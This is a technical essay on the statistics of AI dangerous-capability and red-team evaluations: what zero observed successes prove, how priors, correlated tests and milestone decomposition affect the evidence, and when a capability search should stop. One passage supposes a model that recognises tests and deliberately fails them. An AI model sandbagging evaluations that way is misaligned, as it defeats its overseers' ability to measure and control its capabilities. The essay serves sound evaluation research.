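Showing that events are very rare takes a lot of tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the targets for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The main protection system, which ran on software, had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). A hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. Showing with 99% confidence that the systems meet these targets takes about 4,600 and 46,000 tests without a failure, respectively.

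*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that below a certain event rate, observing no events is uninformative, however many tests can feasibly be run. For example, if a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 99.7% chance that 300 attempts will all fail, so that result hardly distinguishes the model from one that can never succeed. That rate could still matter if an attacker can automate the attempts. The limit depends on what testers count as an event, and partial successes may be common enough to measure.

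### The rule of succession

Evaluators need a prior to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the estimated chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). Before any attempts, it is one half, which is far too high for most difficult tasks.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the one half with a chance p₀ based on outside evidence. A Beta(1, 1/p₀ − 1) prior has mean p₀. Each failure adds one to its second parameter, so after n failures the chance of success on the next attempt is

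1/(n + 1/p₀).

The prior has the same weight as 1/p₀ earlier attempts with one success. If p₀ is 1/100, it takes 100 failures to halve the estimate. The choice of p₀ therefore matters until n is much larger than 1/p₀.

| Prior chance on the first attempt, p₀ | After 30 failures | After 300 failures | After 3,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.1% | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| 1/100 | 0.77% | 0.25% | 0.032% |
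| 1/1,000 | 0.097% | 0.077% | 0.025% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0097% | 0.0077% |

After 300 failures, it hardly matters whether the evaluators' initial estimate was 1/2 or 1/100. But if it was 1/10,000, the tests have barely changed it, and almost all of the evaluators' confidence comes from the prior.

Davidson used the formula to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. He counted each year since 1956 as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it implied that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of success within ten years. With p₀ = 1/300, the chance by 2036 fell to 4%, and his preferred range for p₀, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, gave 1% to 9%. The 64 years of failure were too few to outweigh these strong priors. The forecast deliberately ignores how capable AI systems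 already were, which Davidson lists as a weakness. It is therefore more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a guide to when AGI will arrive.

To choose p₀, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects took. Under this prior, the chance of at least one success in the first m attempts is m/(m + 1/p₀ − 1). In one illustration with made-up data, people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which implies p₀ = 1/61. Evaluators could set p₀ from the share of similar tasks that earlier models solved within their first 20 attempts. Choosing p₀ this way also keeps the answer from depending on what they count as an attempt. Laplace's rule, by contrast, gives a 91% chance of success in ten yearly trials, but 99% if the same ten years count as 120 monthly trials.

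After n failures, the chance of at least one success in m more attempts is

m/(m + n + 1/p₀ − 1).

With p₀ = 1/2 and 300 failures, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in another 300 attempts, and a 91% chance in another 3,000. With p₀ = 1/1,000, the chance in 300 attempts is 19%. Evaluators should therefore report the chance of success over the number of attempts an attacker might make, since a 0.33% chance per attempt can make a model seem safer than it is.

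The formula also implies that someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed, because the prior gives no weight to success being impossible. Davidson added a separate weight of 10% to 20% for that possibility. Some methods for assessing software start with a similar weight.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of succession requires a complete prior distribution, and assessors can rarely justify every part of one. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, requires only the few probabilities they can justify and uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

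In the simplest case, the assessor states one number, θ, the prior probability that the event is impossible. The other 1 − θ belongs to rates above zero, but the assessor doesn't say which. Suppose that n tests produce no events and the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most p. The worst prior follows in three steps:

1. If the event is impossible, a clean record is certain, so this possibility contributes θ × 1.
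2. Any probability on rates between 0 and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there.
3. A rate x above p gives a clean record with probability (1 − x)^n. This is highest when x is barely above p, so the worst prior puts all of the remaining 1 − θ there.

Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case confidence in the claim:

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With p = 1% and n = 300, (1 − p)^n is 0.049. The table shows the resulting confidence and the number of clean tests needed to reach 95%.

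| Prior chance that the event is impossible, θ | Confidence that the rate is at most 1%, after 300 tests | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 75 |
| 50% | 95% | 293 |
| 10% | 69% | 512 |
| 1% | 17% | 751 |

If the tests really are independent, a moderate increase in their number can make up for a weak prior. Lowering θ from 50% to 1% raises the number needed by a factor of 2.6. But if θ is zero, the worst-case confidence is zero no matter how many tests the software passes.

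Evaluators don't have to say that a task is strictly impossible for a model, and few would. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a formula of the same form, in which the assessor states how likely the failure rate is to meet an engineering target. If evaluators give a 50% chance that a model's success rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst prior puts that 50% at exactly 1 in 10,000, and confidence after 300 failed attempts is still 95%.

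The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. Suppose evaluators want to know whether an attacker would succeed at least once in 300 more attempts. With θ = 50%, the worst prior now puts the remaining probability on a success rate of about 0.3%, which is low enough to produce 300 failures fairly often but high enough to make a later success likely. The worst-case chance of a success is 17% with θ = 50% and 52% with θ = 10%. For 3,000 more attempts, the figures are 40% and 84%.

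The worst prior shows how doubtful someone could reasonably be without contradicting the stated evidence. Salako and Muhammad stress that assessors aren't meant to believe this prior, which they couldn't identify before seeing the test results.

An assessor who leaves the shape of the prior open may need many more tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* calculates how many failure-free tests would support a 99% chance that software handles its next 46 demands. With a flat prior, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor states only how much probability the flat prior puts in each of three intervals, the answer can be 46,861. So most of the confidence after 4,602 tests came from the prior's shape within the intervals, a shape the assessor may have chosen for convenience.

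The paper also considers software that fails once and is then repaired. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the whole record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count. Under this approach, with a flat prior, one failure raises the total number of tests needed from 4,602 to 9,229. The same applies if a model succeeds once at a dangerous task and its developer trains it to stop. Evaluators who restart the count are assuming that the extra training worked, which is one of the things they need to test.

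### Which assumptions are cautious for a capability

Software assessors often start with good evidence in the software's favour. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor is 90% confident that the software meets its target before seeing it in operation. Such confidence can be based on independent tests, a rigorous development process and experience with comparable systems. Salako and Muhammad also suggest using structured interviews with experts to turn this evidence into a probability.

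Much of that evidence has no equivalent for a dangerous capability. Engineers design a protection system not to fail, whereas AI developers train models to succeed at as many tasks as possible. A cautious evaluator therefore starts by assuming that the model probably can succeed, which means setting a low θ. A high θ needs a specific reason, such as a task that requires equipment outside the stated limit.

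Evaluators also have to be careful in choosing p₀, the chance they give a model of succeeding on its first attempt if success is possible at all. In the rule of succession alone, a high p₀ is cautious because it always gives a higher chance of success on the next attempt. Once the prior includes a probability θ that success is impossible, a high p₀ can lower that chance instead. If θ is 10%, 300 failures raise the probability that success is impossible to 97% when p₀ is 1/2, but only to 13% when p₀ is 1/1,000.

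The failures seem convincing in the first case because, under the prior, a capable model would almost certainly have succeeded by then. The most cautious assumption is that the capability is probably present but hard to elicit. Whether a capability is present and how easily it can be elicited correspond to the number of capabilities and the detection rate in Goel and Okumoto's formula.

### When the tests are correlated

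All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor isn't sure of that. In their model, x is the failure rate and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many tests are run.

In one example, the assessor gives a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises, peaks, then falls towards zero. If the assessor assumes independence, confidence approaches certainty instead. Doubts about negative correlation make no noticeable difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise found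 that clean tests can eventually undermine confidence when the earlier evidence is weak.

Confidence falls because even good software should fail eventually if its failure rate is above zero. A long enough run of clean tests makes it more plausible that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the checking procedure missed failures. The fall towards zero depends on a prior that gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that giving that possibility some weight makes doubts about whether the tests are independent matter much less.

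Even a small chance that test outcomes are not independent can limit what testing achieves. Take the earlier formula with p = 1%, and suppose that if the event is possible, there is a 5% chance that all the tests share one outcome. With θ = 50%, confidence that the event is impossible after 300 clean tests falls from 95% to 91%, and no number of further tests can raise it above 95%. With θ = 10%, it falls from 69% to 54%, with a ceiling of 69%. In both cases, no number of clean tests can give more confidence than about 300 independent ones would.

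Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model assumes the same correlation throughout testing, so it can't represent software updates or conditions that come and go. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* adds that the assessor's prior statements strongly influence the answer when failure rates are very low, and that researchers still don't know how best to derive those statements from different kinds of evidence.

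### Three hundred runs of one method

For AI models, correlation can easily be much stronger than in these examples. If evaluators run the same prompt and scaffold 300 times, they learn a lot about that method and much less about what other methods would show.

An example with invented numbers shows how varying the test method can help more than repeating it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability. If it does, there is a 60% chance that their method suits the model and a 40% chance that the method never works. A method that suits the model succeeds in 1% of runs. After 300 failed runs, the probability that the model has the capability is 30%, and unlimited further runs with the same method would lower it only to 29%. If the evaluators instead divide the 300 runs equally among five methods, each with an independent 60% chance of suiting the model, and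 all the runs fail, the probability falls to 17%. Real methods often fail for the same reasons, so the actual benefit of using several would be smaller.

If a model recognised tests and deliberately failed them, the results of all the runs would also have a common cause. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if one such policy controls behaviour in every test, combining many kinds of test provides less evidence than one would expect from their number.

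Developers' published zeros are difficult to compare because developers count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one selected result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google made between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. None of these totals can simply replace n in the formulas above. A 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule might not mean exactly zero successes. The selection was too narrow to show how common these practices are.

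### Zeros at each step of a task

Evaluators can try to learn more from a few runs by dividing a long task into milestones and testing each one separately. They set up the situation at the start of each milestone, so the agent doesn't have to get there on its own. Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 on tasks that an AI agent might need to complete to spread by itself. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

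*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for one model, a record of forty failures at the complete task would give an upper limit of 8.8% on its success rate, at 97.5% confidence. With ten failures at each of four milestones, the same method limits the chance of passing all four in a row to 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

The limit is almost 1,500 times lower for the same number of attempts entirely because Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the separate tests, whatever happened earlier in the run. If one underlying skill determined success at all four milestones, a run that passed one would pass the others too, and the limit would return to 8.8%.

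An agent's chance of finishing a task also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before the limit on its chance of finishing the whole task exceeded 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it can make at least 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation, compared with 10 if it keeps its progress. An agent that can save its work and resume it later is closer to keeping its progress, so evaluators who assumed a full restart could greatly overstate what they can conclude from the zeros.

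We can't confirm from the test record that the prepared situations are as favourable as those the agent would reach on its own. They may be less favourable, since Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

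## When to stop a test campaign that has found little

In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool for determining when an AI evaluation has run enough trials. Evaluators usually fix the number in advance, say ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, and run all of them even if the answer is clear halfway through. Optstop checks the results as they arrive and ends each part of the test once its results are precise enough. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities also have to decide whether to keep searching for abilities that no test has revealed.

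### How optstop decides

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes Optstop, a tool with two stopping rules. Both use a credible interval, the range that contains the model's success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the prior and the results. The precision rule stops testing when the interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. The stabilisation rule stops testing when the interval's width has levelled off. To test for this, the tool fits a straight line to the last 15 widths and checks whether the slope is close to zero. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end. The tool applies both rules to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark.

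The interval depends on a prior. For a group of pass-or-fail tasks, optstop assumes

log[θ_i / (1 − θ_i)] = μ + σz_i,

where θ_i is the success rate on task i, μ is the typical level, σ is the variation between tasks, and z_i follows a standard normal distribution. By default, μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and σ has an exponential prior with mean 1. A typical task therefore has a 95% chance of a success rate between about 5% and 95%, and only about a 0.1% chance of one below 1%. Pilditch says that 10 to 20 tasks are usually enough to override a badly placed prior when performance is moderate. For a cyberattack that nobody expects the model to complete, this is an odd place to start, though it errs towards assuming too much capability.

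Evaluators who have earlier results for the same benchmark can use them to move the centre of the prior. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), which also samples until intervals reach a chosen width, suggests using an older version's results as the prior for a newer model. Its formula counts each old attempt as much as a new one. If the old version failed a question 20 times and the new version answers it correctly ten times out of ten, the estimated success rate is 34% with the old results and 92% without them. In drug-trial terms, this is a power prior with δ = 1. Giving the old results full weight is hard to defend when the new model is supposed to be better.

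When successes are rare, a short run of failures can make the interval narrow before the first success appears. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. With a flat prior, which is simpler than the one optstop uses, 68 failures in a row would meet the threshold without this multiplier, and 348 would meet it with the multiplier.

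Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without it, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But he had set the safeguard to start when the estimate was below 10%. At the default setting of 1%, the tool might have stopped at 120 trials anyway, because the estimate was still 2.7%. Evaluators who are looking for rare successes should consider raising that setting.

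In the main experiment, optstop cut 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials in each of nine settings. Its estimates differed from the full run's by 0.6 percentage points on average. For pass-or-fail tests, it cut 59% to 84% of trials. The lowest success rate in any setting was about 5%, so the experiment didn't test the safeguard for rare successes. Stopping early also saves less in smaller tests. In a test the size of AISI's cyber study, with 355 planned attempts, the flat-prior calculation would cut only the last seven if the model failed every time.

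### What a precise zero leaves open

Optstop measures how often a model succeeds under one setup. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that such a rate depends on the scoring rule, the assumed threat and how testers sample, as well as on the elicitation. If a model fails 2,000 attempts with a simple scaffold, optstop can rightly report a narrow interval near zero, but the model might still succeed with a better scaffold.

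*Optimal stopping*, the AISI post that introduced the tool, repeats the warning about fixed budgets from AISI's token studies. A settled interval, like a flat success curve, shows only what more of the same testing would add.

The tool still helps in a search for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators can stop repeating tests with clear results and use the remaining trials for other methods. Even the smallest reduction in the experiment would free about 1,140 trials in a plan for 2,000. But to decide whether more searching is worthwhile, evaluators need to compare the resources it would take with what it is likely to find.

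### When another week is worth its cost

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, derives a rule for this from the example of a proofreader. Each reading costs c₁, and each misprint left in the text costs c₂. Let R be the expected number of misprints remaining and D the number that the next reading should find. If the proofreader stops now, the expected further cost is

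c₂R.

If the proofreader reads the text once more and then stops, it is

c₁ + c₂(R − D).

Stopping now is at least as cheap when

D ≤ c₁/c₂.

For an AI evaluation, a week of searching replaces a reading, and c₂ is the loss that a discovery would avert. Evaluators should stop when D, the expected number of discoveries in the next week, multiplied by c₂ is less than the week's cost. In Goel and Okumoto's formula, testers find each remaining capability at a weekly rate b, so D is approximately bR, where R is the expected number of capabilities remaining.

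Software engineers have used the same trade-off since about 1980 to decide when to release a program. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes an early version by Goel and Okumoto, who treated both the expected number of bugs, a, and the detection rate, b, as known. In their model, testing is worthwhile only if ab, the expected rate of finding bugs on the first day, exceeds a threshold set by the costs.

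Dalal and Mallows published a version in 1988 that doesn't require a known total. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* explains their rule for large programs. If a day of testing costs f, fixing a bug after release costs c more than fixing it before, and testers have found k bugs by day t, they should stop when

(f/c) × (e^(bt) − 1)/b ≥ k.

This is the proofreader's rule with the total estimated as k/(1 − e^(−bt)), the number found divided by the share that testers are expected to have found by time t. In a simulated program with 1,250 bugs and f/c = 5, the rule stops testing after 82 days. By then testers have found 989 bugs and estimate that 261 remain, which is exactly right. This match makes the estimate look better than it should, because b is estimated from the whole simulated record, including days after the stopping point.

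The large-program formula is useless for a search that has found nothing. Its estimate of the total is proportional to k, the number found, so when k is zero the formula gives a stopping time of day zero, before any testing. A prior on the total solves this problem, but the prior can then determine the decision.

The proofreader's rule is based only on the next step. According to the textbook chapter, continuing is right whenever the rule indicates it, but stopping is certain to be right only if no later result could make the rule indicate continuing again. A search with a gamma prior on the total doesn't meet that condition, because each discovery raises the estimate of how many remain, so the rule can end the search too early.

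Calculating exactly when to stop requires working backwards through every result that future weeks could bring. Soyer describes this as a decision tree with new expectations and choices at each stage, which is hard to compute even for a limited number of stages. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003) instead derives a one-step rule that holds under stated conditions.

### Eight weeks with no discoveries

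In this example with invented numbers, two analysts, Ana and Ben, review a campaign that has found no dangerous capabilities in a model after eight weeks of searching. Both began with a Gamma(2, 0.5) prior on the expected total, with a mean of 4. Ana thinks the methods have a detection rate of 0.25 a week, so they should have found 86% of the capabilities present. Ben thinks the rate is 0.0625 a week, so they should have found only 39%.

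After n discoveries in t weeks, the expected number remaining is

R = (α + n) × e^(−bt) / (β + 1 − e^(−bt)).

For Ana, this is 2 × 0.135/1.365 = 0.20, and the expected discoveries in the next week are 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050. For Ben, R is 2 × 0.607/0.893 = 1.36, and the next week should bring 0.0625 × 1.36 = 0.085. (These weekly figures ignore the small fall in R during the week. The exact ones are 0.044 and 0.082.)

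Suppose each discovery would avert a loss of $5 million and a week of searching costs $300,000, which is 0.06 of that amount. Ana stops because 0.050 is less than 0.06, while Ben continues. They have the same prior on the number of capabilities, the same test results and the same costs, and disagree only about how well the search works.

The cost ratio is also uncertain. Doubling the loss averted to $10 million would make Ana continue too. If each discovery averted a loss of $1 billion, the ratio would be 0.0003, and Ana would stop only after 28 weeks of finding nothing, and Ben after 90. For capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, the rule will often require testing for longer than a developer is willing to wait, so a deadline will end the search instead.

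*Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) includes lost business in the cost of further testing, and customer dissatisfaction in the cost of releasing a program with faults. Many of the people harmed by a dangerous AI model may not be customers. A developer that counts the full cost of delay but only its own share of the harm will stop testing too early.

### Changing the prior and the number of discoveries

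Ana and Ben now repeat the calculation with a vaguer prior, Gamma(0.5, 0.125). It has the same mean of 4, but its standard deviation is 5.7 instead of 2.8. The table also shows what they would decide if they had made one discovery or five in the eight weeks. A week still costs 0.06 of the loss averted.

| Prior | Found | Ana: still undiscovered | Ana: expected next week | Ben: still undiscovered | Ben: expected next week |
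|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.050, stop | 1.36 | 0.085, continue |
| Gamma(2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.074, continue | 2.04 | 0.127, continue |
| Gamma(2, 0.5) | 5 | 0.69 | 0.174, continue | 4.75 | 0.297, continue |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.125) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.017, stop | 0.58 | 0.037, stop |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.125) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.051, stop | 1.75 | 0.110, continue |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.125) | 5 | 0.75 | 0.188, continue | 6.43 | 0.402, continue |

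If the search has found nothing, Ben stops under the vaguer prior, much as the evaluators did under the "robust" mixture in the drug-trial section. The vaguer prior, Gamma(0.5, 0.125), gives a 33% chance that the model has no dangerous capabilities, compared with 11% for Gamma(2, 0.5), so finding nothing lowers the estimate much further.

One find also has a larger effect under the vaguer prior, where it triples the expected number remaining, than under Gamma(2, 0.5), where it raises that number by half. After five finds, the vaguer prior gives the higher estimates, but Ana and Ben would both continue under either prior. With zero or one find, their decision depends on beliefs that the test results have hardly changed.

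Estimates from a vague prior change sharply with new evidence, which also makes it riskier to look only one week ahead. Suppose Ben uses the vaguer prior, has found nothing, and a week of testing costs only 0.04 of the loss that one discovery averts. He expects 0.035 discoveries in the next week, so under the rule he would stop. But he has a 3.4% chance of finding something, after which he would expect 1.5 more discoveries, and another 14 weeks of searching for them would have a net value of 0.34. The next week is therefore worth at least 0.035 + 0.034 × 0.34 = 0.047, which is more than it costs. Evaluators whose figures fall just below the threshold should check further ahead before they stop.

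### Why an empty search can't settle the disagreement

If q is the share of capabilities that testers should have found by now and a is the expected total, the probability of finding none is

e^(−aq).

As with early bug records, the chance of an empty record depends only on the product of the expected total and the share the search would find. If the expected total is 1 and Ana is right about the search, that chance is 42%, and about 0.14 capabilities should remain. If the expected total is 2.2 and Ben is right, the chance is also 42%, but about 1.3 should remain.

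Searching for longer with the same methods can't distinguish a model with no dangerous capabilities from one with several that those methods can never find. The search will find nothing in either case, so evaluators who thought the two equally likely at the start should still think so after a hundred weeks. Evaluators who have found nothing also have no discovery dates to show whether discoveries are becoming less frequent.

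A prior can make finding nothing look more informative about the search than it is. Suppose a third analyst gives Ana's and Ben's detection rates equal probability before the campaign and uses the Gamma(2, 0.5) prior. The chance of finding nothing is 13% at Ana's rate and 31% at Ben's, so finding nothing raises the probability that Ben is right from 50% to 70%. Most of that increase comes from the prior's mean of four capabilities. With a Gamma(2, 5) prior, whose mean is 0.4, the same result would raise the probability only to 54%.

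The problem remains even without a prior on the total. Dalal and Mallows's *Buying with Exact Confidence* gives a stopping rule that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that no more than a chosen number of faults remain. The rule works for any total larger than that number, but testers have to know how long faults take to find. Suppose a model has one dangerous capability and evaluators want at most a 5% chance of missing it. If they find nothing, they have to keep searching until e^(−bt) falls to 0.05, which takes 12 weeks at Ana's rate and 48 at Ben's.

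Outside evidence about the detection rate can distinguish between them. If an eight-week blind campaign found 8 of 10 planted capabilities, that result would be 27 times as likely at Ana's rate as at Ben's. This would settle the matter if planted capabilities were as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful.

### Stopping a search is not the same as clearing a model

When the one-step rule says to stop, the expected discoveries in the next week have fallen to c₁/c₂. Since D is about bR, the number still expected to remain at that moment is

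R = (c₁/c₂)/b.

The prior on the total affects how soon the search reaches this point, but not how many capabilities remain when it does. In the example, with the Gamma(2, 0.5) prior and no discoveries, Ana would reach it after 7.3 weeks, when she would expect 0.24 capabilities to remain, and Ben would reach it after 11.5 weeks, when he would expect 0.96. Ben would stop even though he expected the model to have about one undiscovered dangerous capability.

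Under the rule, a poor enough search ends almost at once. With the Gamma(2, 0.5) prior and a true detection rate of 0.01 a week, the expected number of capabilities remaining after eight empty weeks is 3.2, but another week is expected to find only 0.03, too few to justify more searching. With the same prior, testing continues after eight empty weeks only if the detection rate is between about 0.025 and 0.21. Testing stops above that range because the search has probably found nearly everything there was to find, but it also stops below the range, where the search has had little chance to find anything.

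Differences in how hard capabilities are to find can have a similar effect. The distribution of detection rates from the software section has the same mean as Ana's rate but leaves 45% of capabilities undiscovered after eight weeks. The expected number remaining is 0.85, more than four times Ana's figure. The expected number of discoveries in the next week is still only 0.042, because most of the remaining capabilities are hard to find.

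*Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) proposes that testers stop when the total size of the bugs expected in the next phase is very small, where a bug's size is the number of inputs that would reach it. For AI models, expected harm would be a better measure than size.

Evaluators therefore need one limit for ending a search and another for clearing a model for release. The one-step rule can supply the first. For the second, they could state the largest expected number of undiscovered capabilities, or the largest expected harm, that they would accept.

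If a search stalls while too many capabilities are expected to remain, that is a reason to change methods. Ben expects 1.36 capabilities to remain. If a new scaffold could find each one at a rate of 0.25 a week, its first week should bring 0.34 discoveries, four times as many as another week with the old methods. It would be worth using even if it cost five times as much per week. Ben calculated that he should continue, but he would do better to spend the money on the new scaffold.

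### What evaluators should report

Before the search begins, evaluators should write down the priors they consider reasonable, the range of detection rates and the evidence for it, the cost ratio, and the limit for clearing the model. If they choose these afterwards, they can nearly always find a combination that supports the decision they prefer.

Evaluators should also explain how they count costs and discoveries. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) recommends publishing stopping rules because figures for a single successful run, a whole search campaign and the cost of the run that happened to succeed mean very different things. It also notes that many failed attempts produced plausible bug reports. A count of zero therefore depends on how carefully the candidates were checked, so evaluators should report how many they rejected and why.

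After the search, testers should show the decision under each prior and detection rate. In software testing, for example, Wiper and Wilson calculated the best length for a further test period under each of their priors. In AI evaluation, Pilditch repeated his analysis of optstop's accuracy with four priors and got nearly identical estimates, so he could reasonably say that the data had determined the result.

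The table below does this for Ana and Ben's empty search. It adds a third prior, Gamma(8, 2), for someone who puts more trust in the earlier models that suggested a mean of 4. The fourth column shows the prior mean at which the decision would flip, with β held fixed. The last column shows how long the whole search would have to last without a discovery to meet the stopping rule.

| Prior | Detection rate per week | Decision after eight weeks | Decision flips at a prior mean of | Empty weeks before stopping |
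|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(8, 2) | 0.25 | Continue | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Gamma(8, 2) | 0.0625 | Continue | 1.9 | 18.2 |
| Gamma(2, 0.5) | 0.25 | Stop | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Gamma(2, 0.5) | 0.0625 | Continue | 2.8 | 11.5 |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.125) | 0.25 | Stop | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.125) | 0.0625 | Stop | 6.6 | 4.8 |

Ana should stop under three of the combinations and continue under the other three, so the results haven't settled the question. With the Gamma(2, 0.5) prior, a small disagreement about the prior mean could change the decision. She would continue if the mean were 4.8 instead of 4, and few people could claim to know the expected number of capabilities that precisely. With the vaguest prior, the mean would have to be 14 for her to continue, so her decision to stop is much less sensitive to the mean. But it depends heavily on her having chosen such a vague prior.

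Evaluators should also report a flip point for the detection rate. The analyst who gave Ana's and Ben's rates equal probability before the campaign would continue after eight weeks without a discovery, because they would expect 0.074 discoveries in the next week. With the same prior on the total, they would stop only if they had given Ana's rate a probability above about 85%.

The last column shows how much more testing would make the analysts agree. After 18.2 weeks without a discovery, stopping would be the right choice under all six combinations. Reaching that point would take ten more weeks and cost about 0.6 of the loss that one discovery would avert. If the evaluators could first establish that the detection rate is 0.25, they would need less than two more weeks. If the rate turned out to be 0.0625, stopping would eventually be right under all three priors, but about one capability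 would still be expected to remain under each. Spending money to measure or raise the detection rate is therefore likely to help more than the ten extra weeks of testing.

Sometimes, even after as much testing as is feasible, the decision to stop still depends on which reasonable prior the evaluators use. They should then report that their choice of prior determined when they stopped, and describe a reasonable prior that would have led them to continue.
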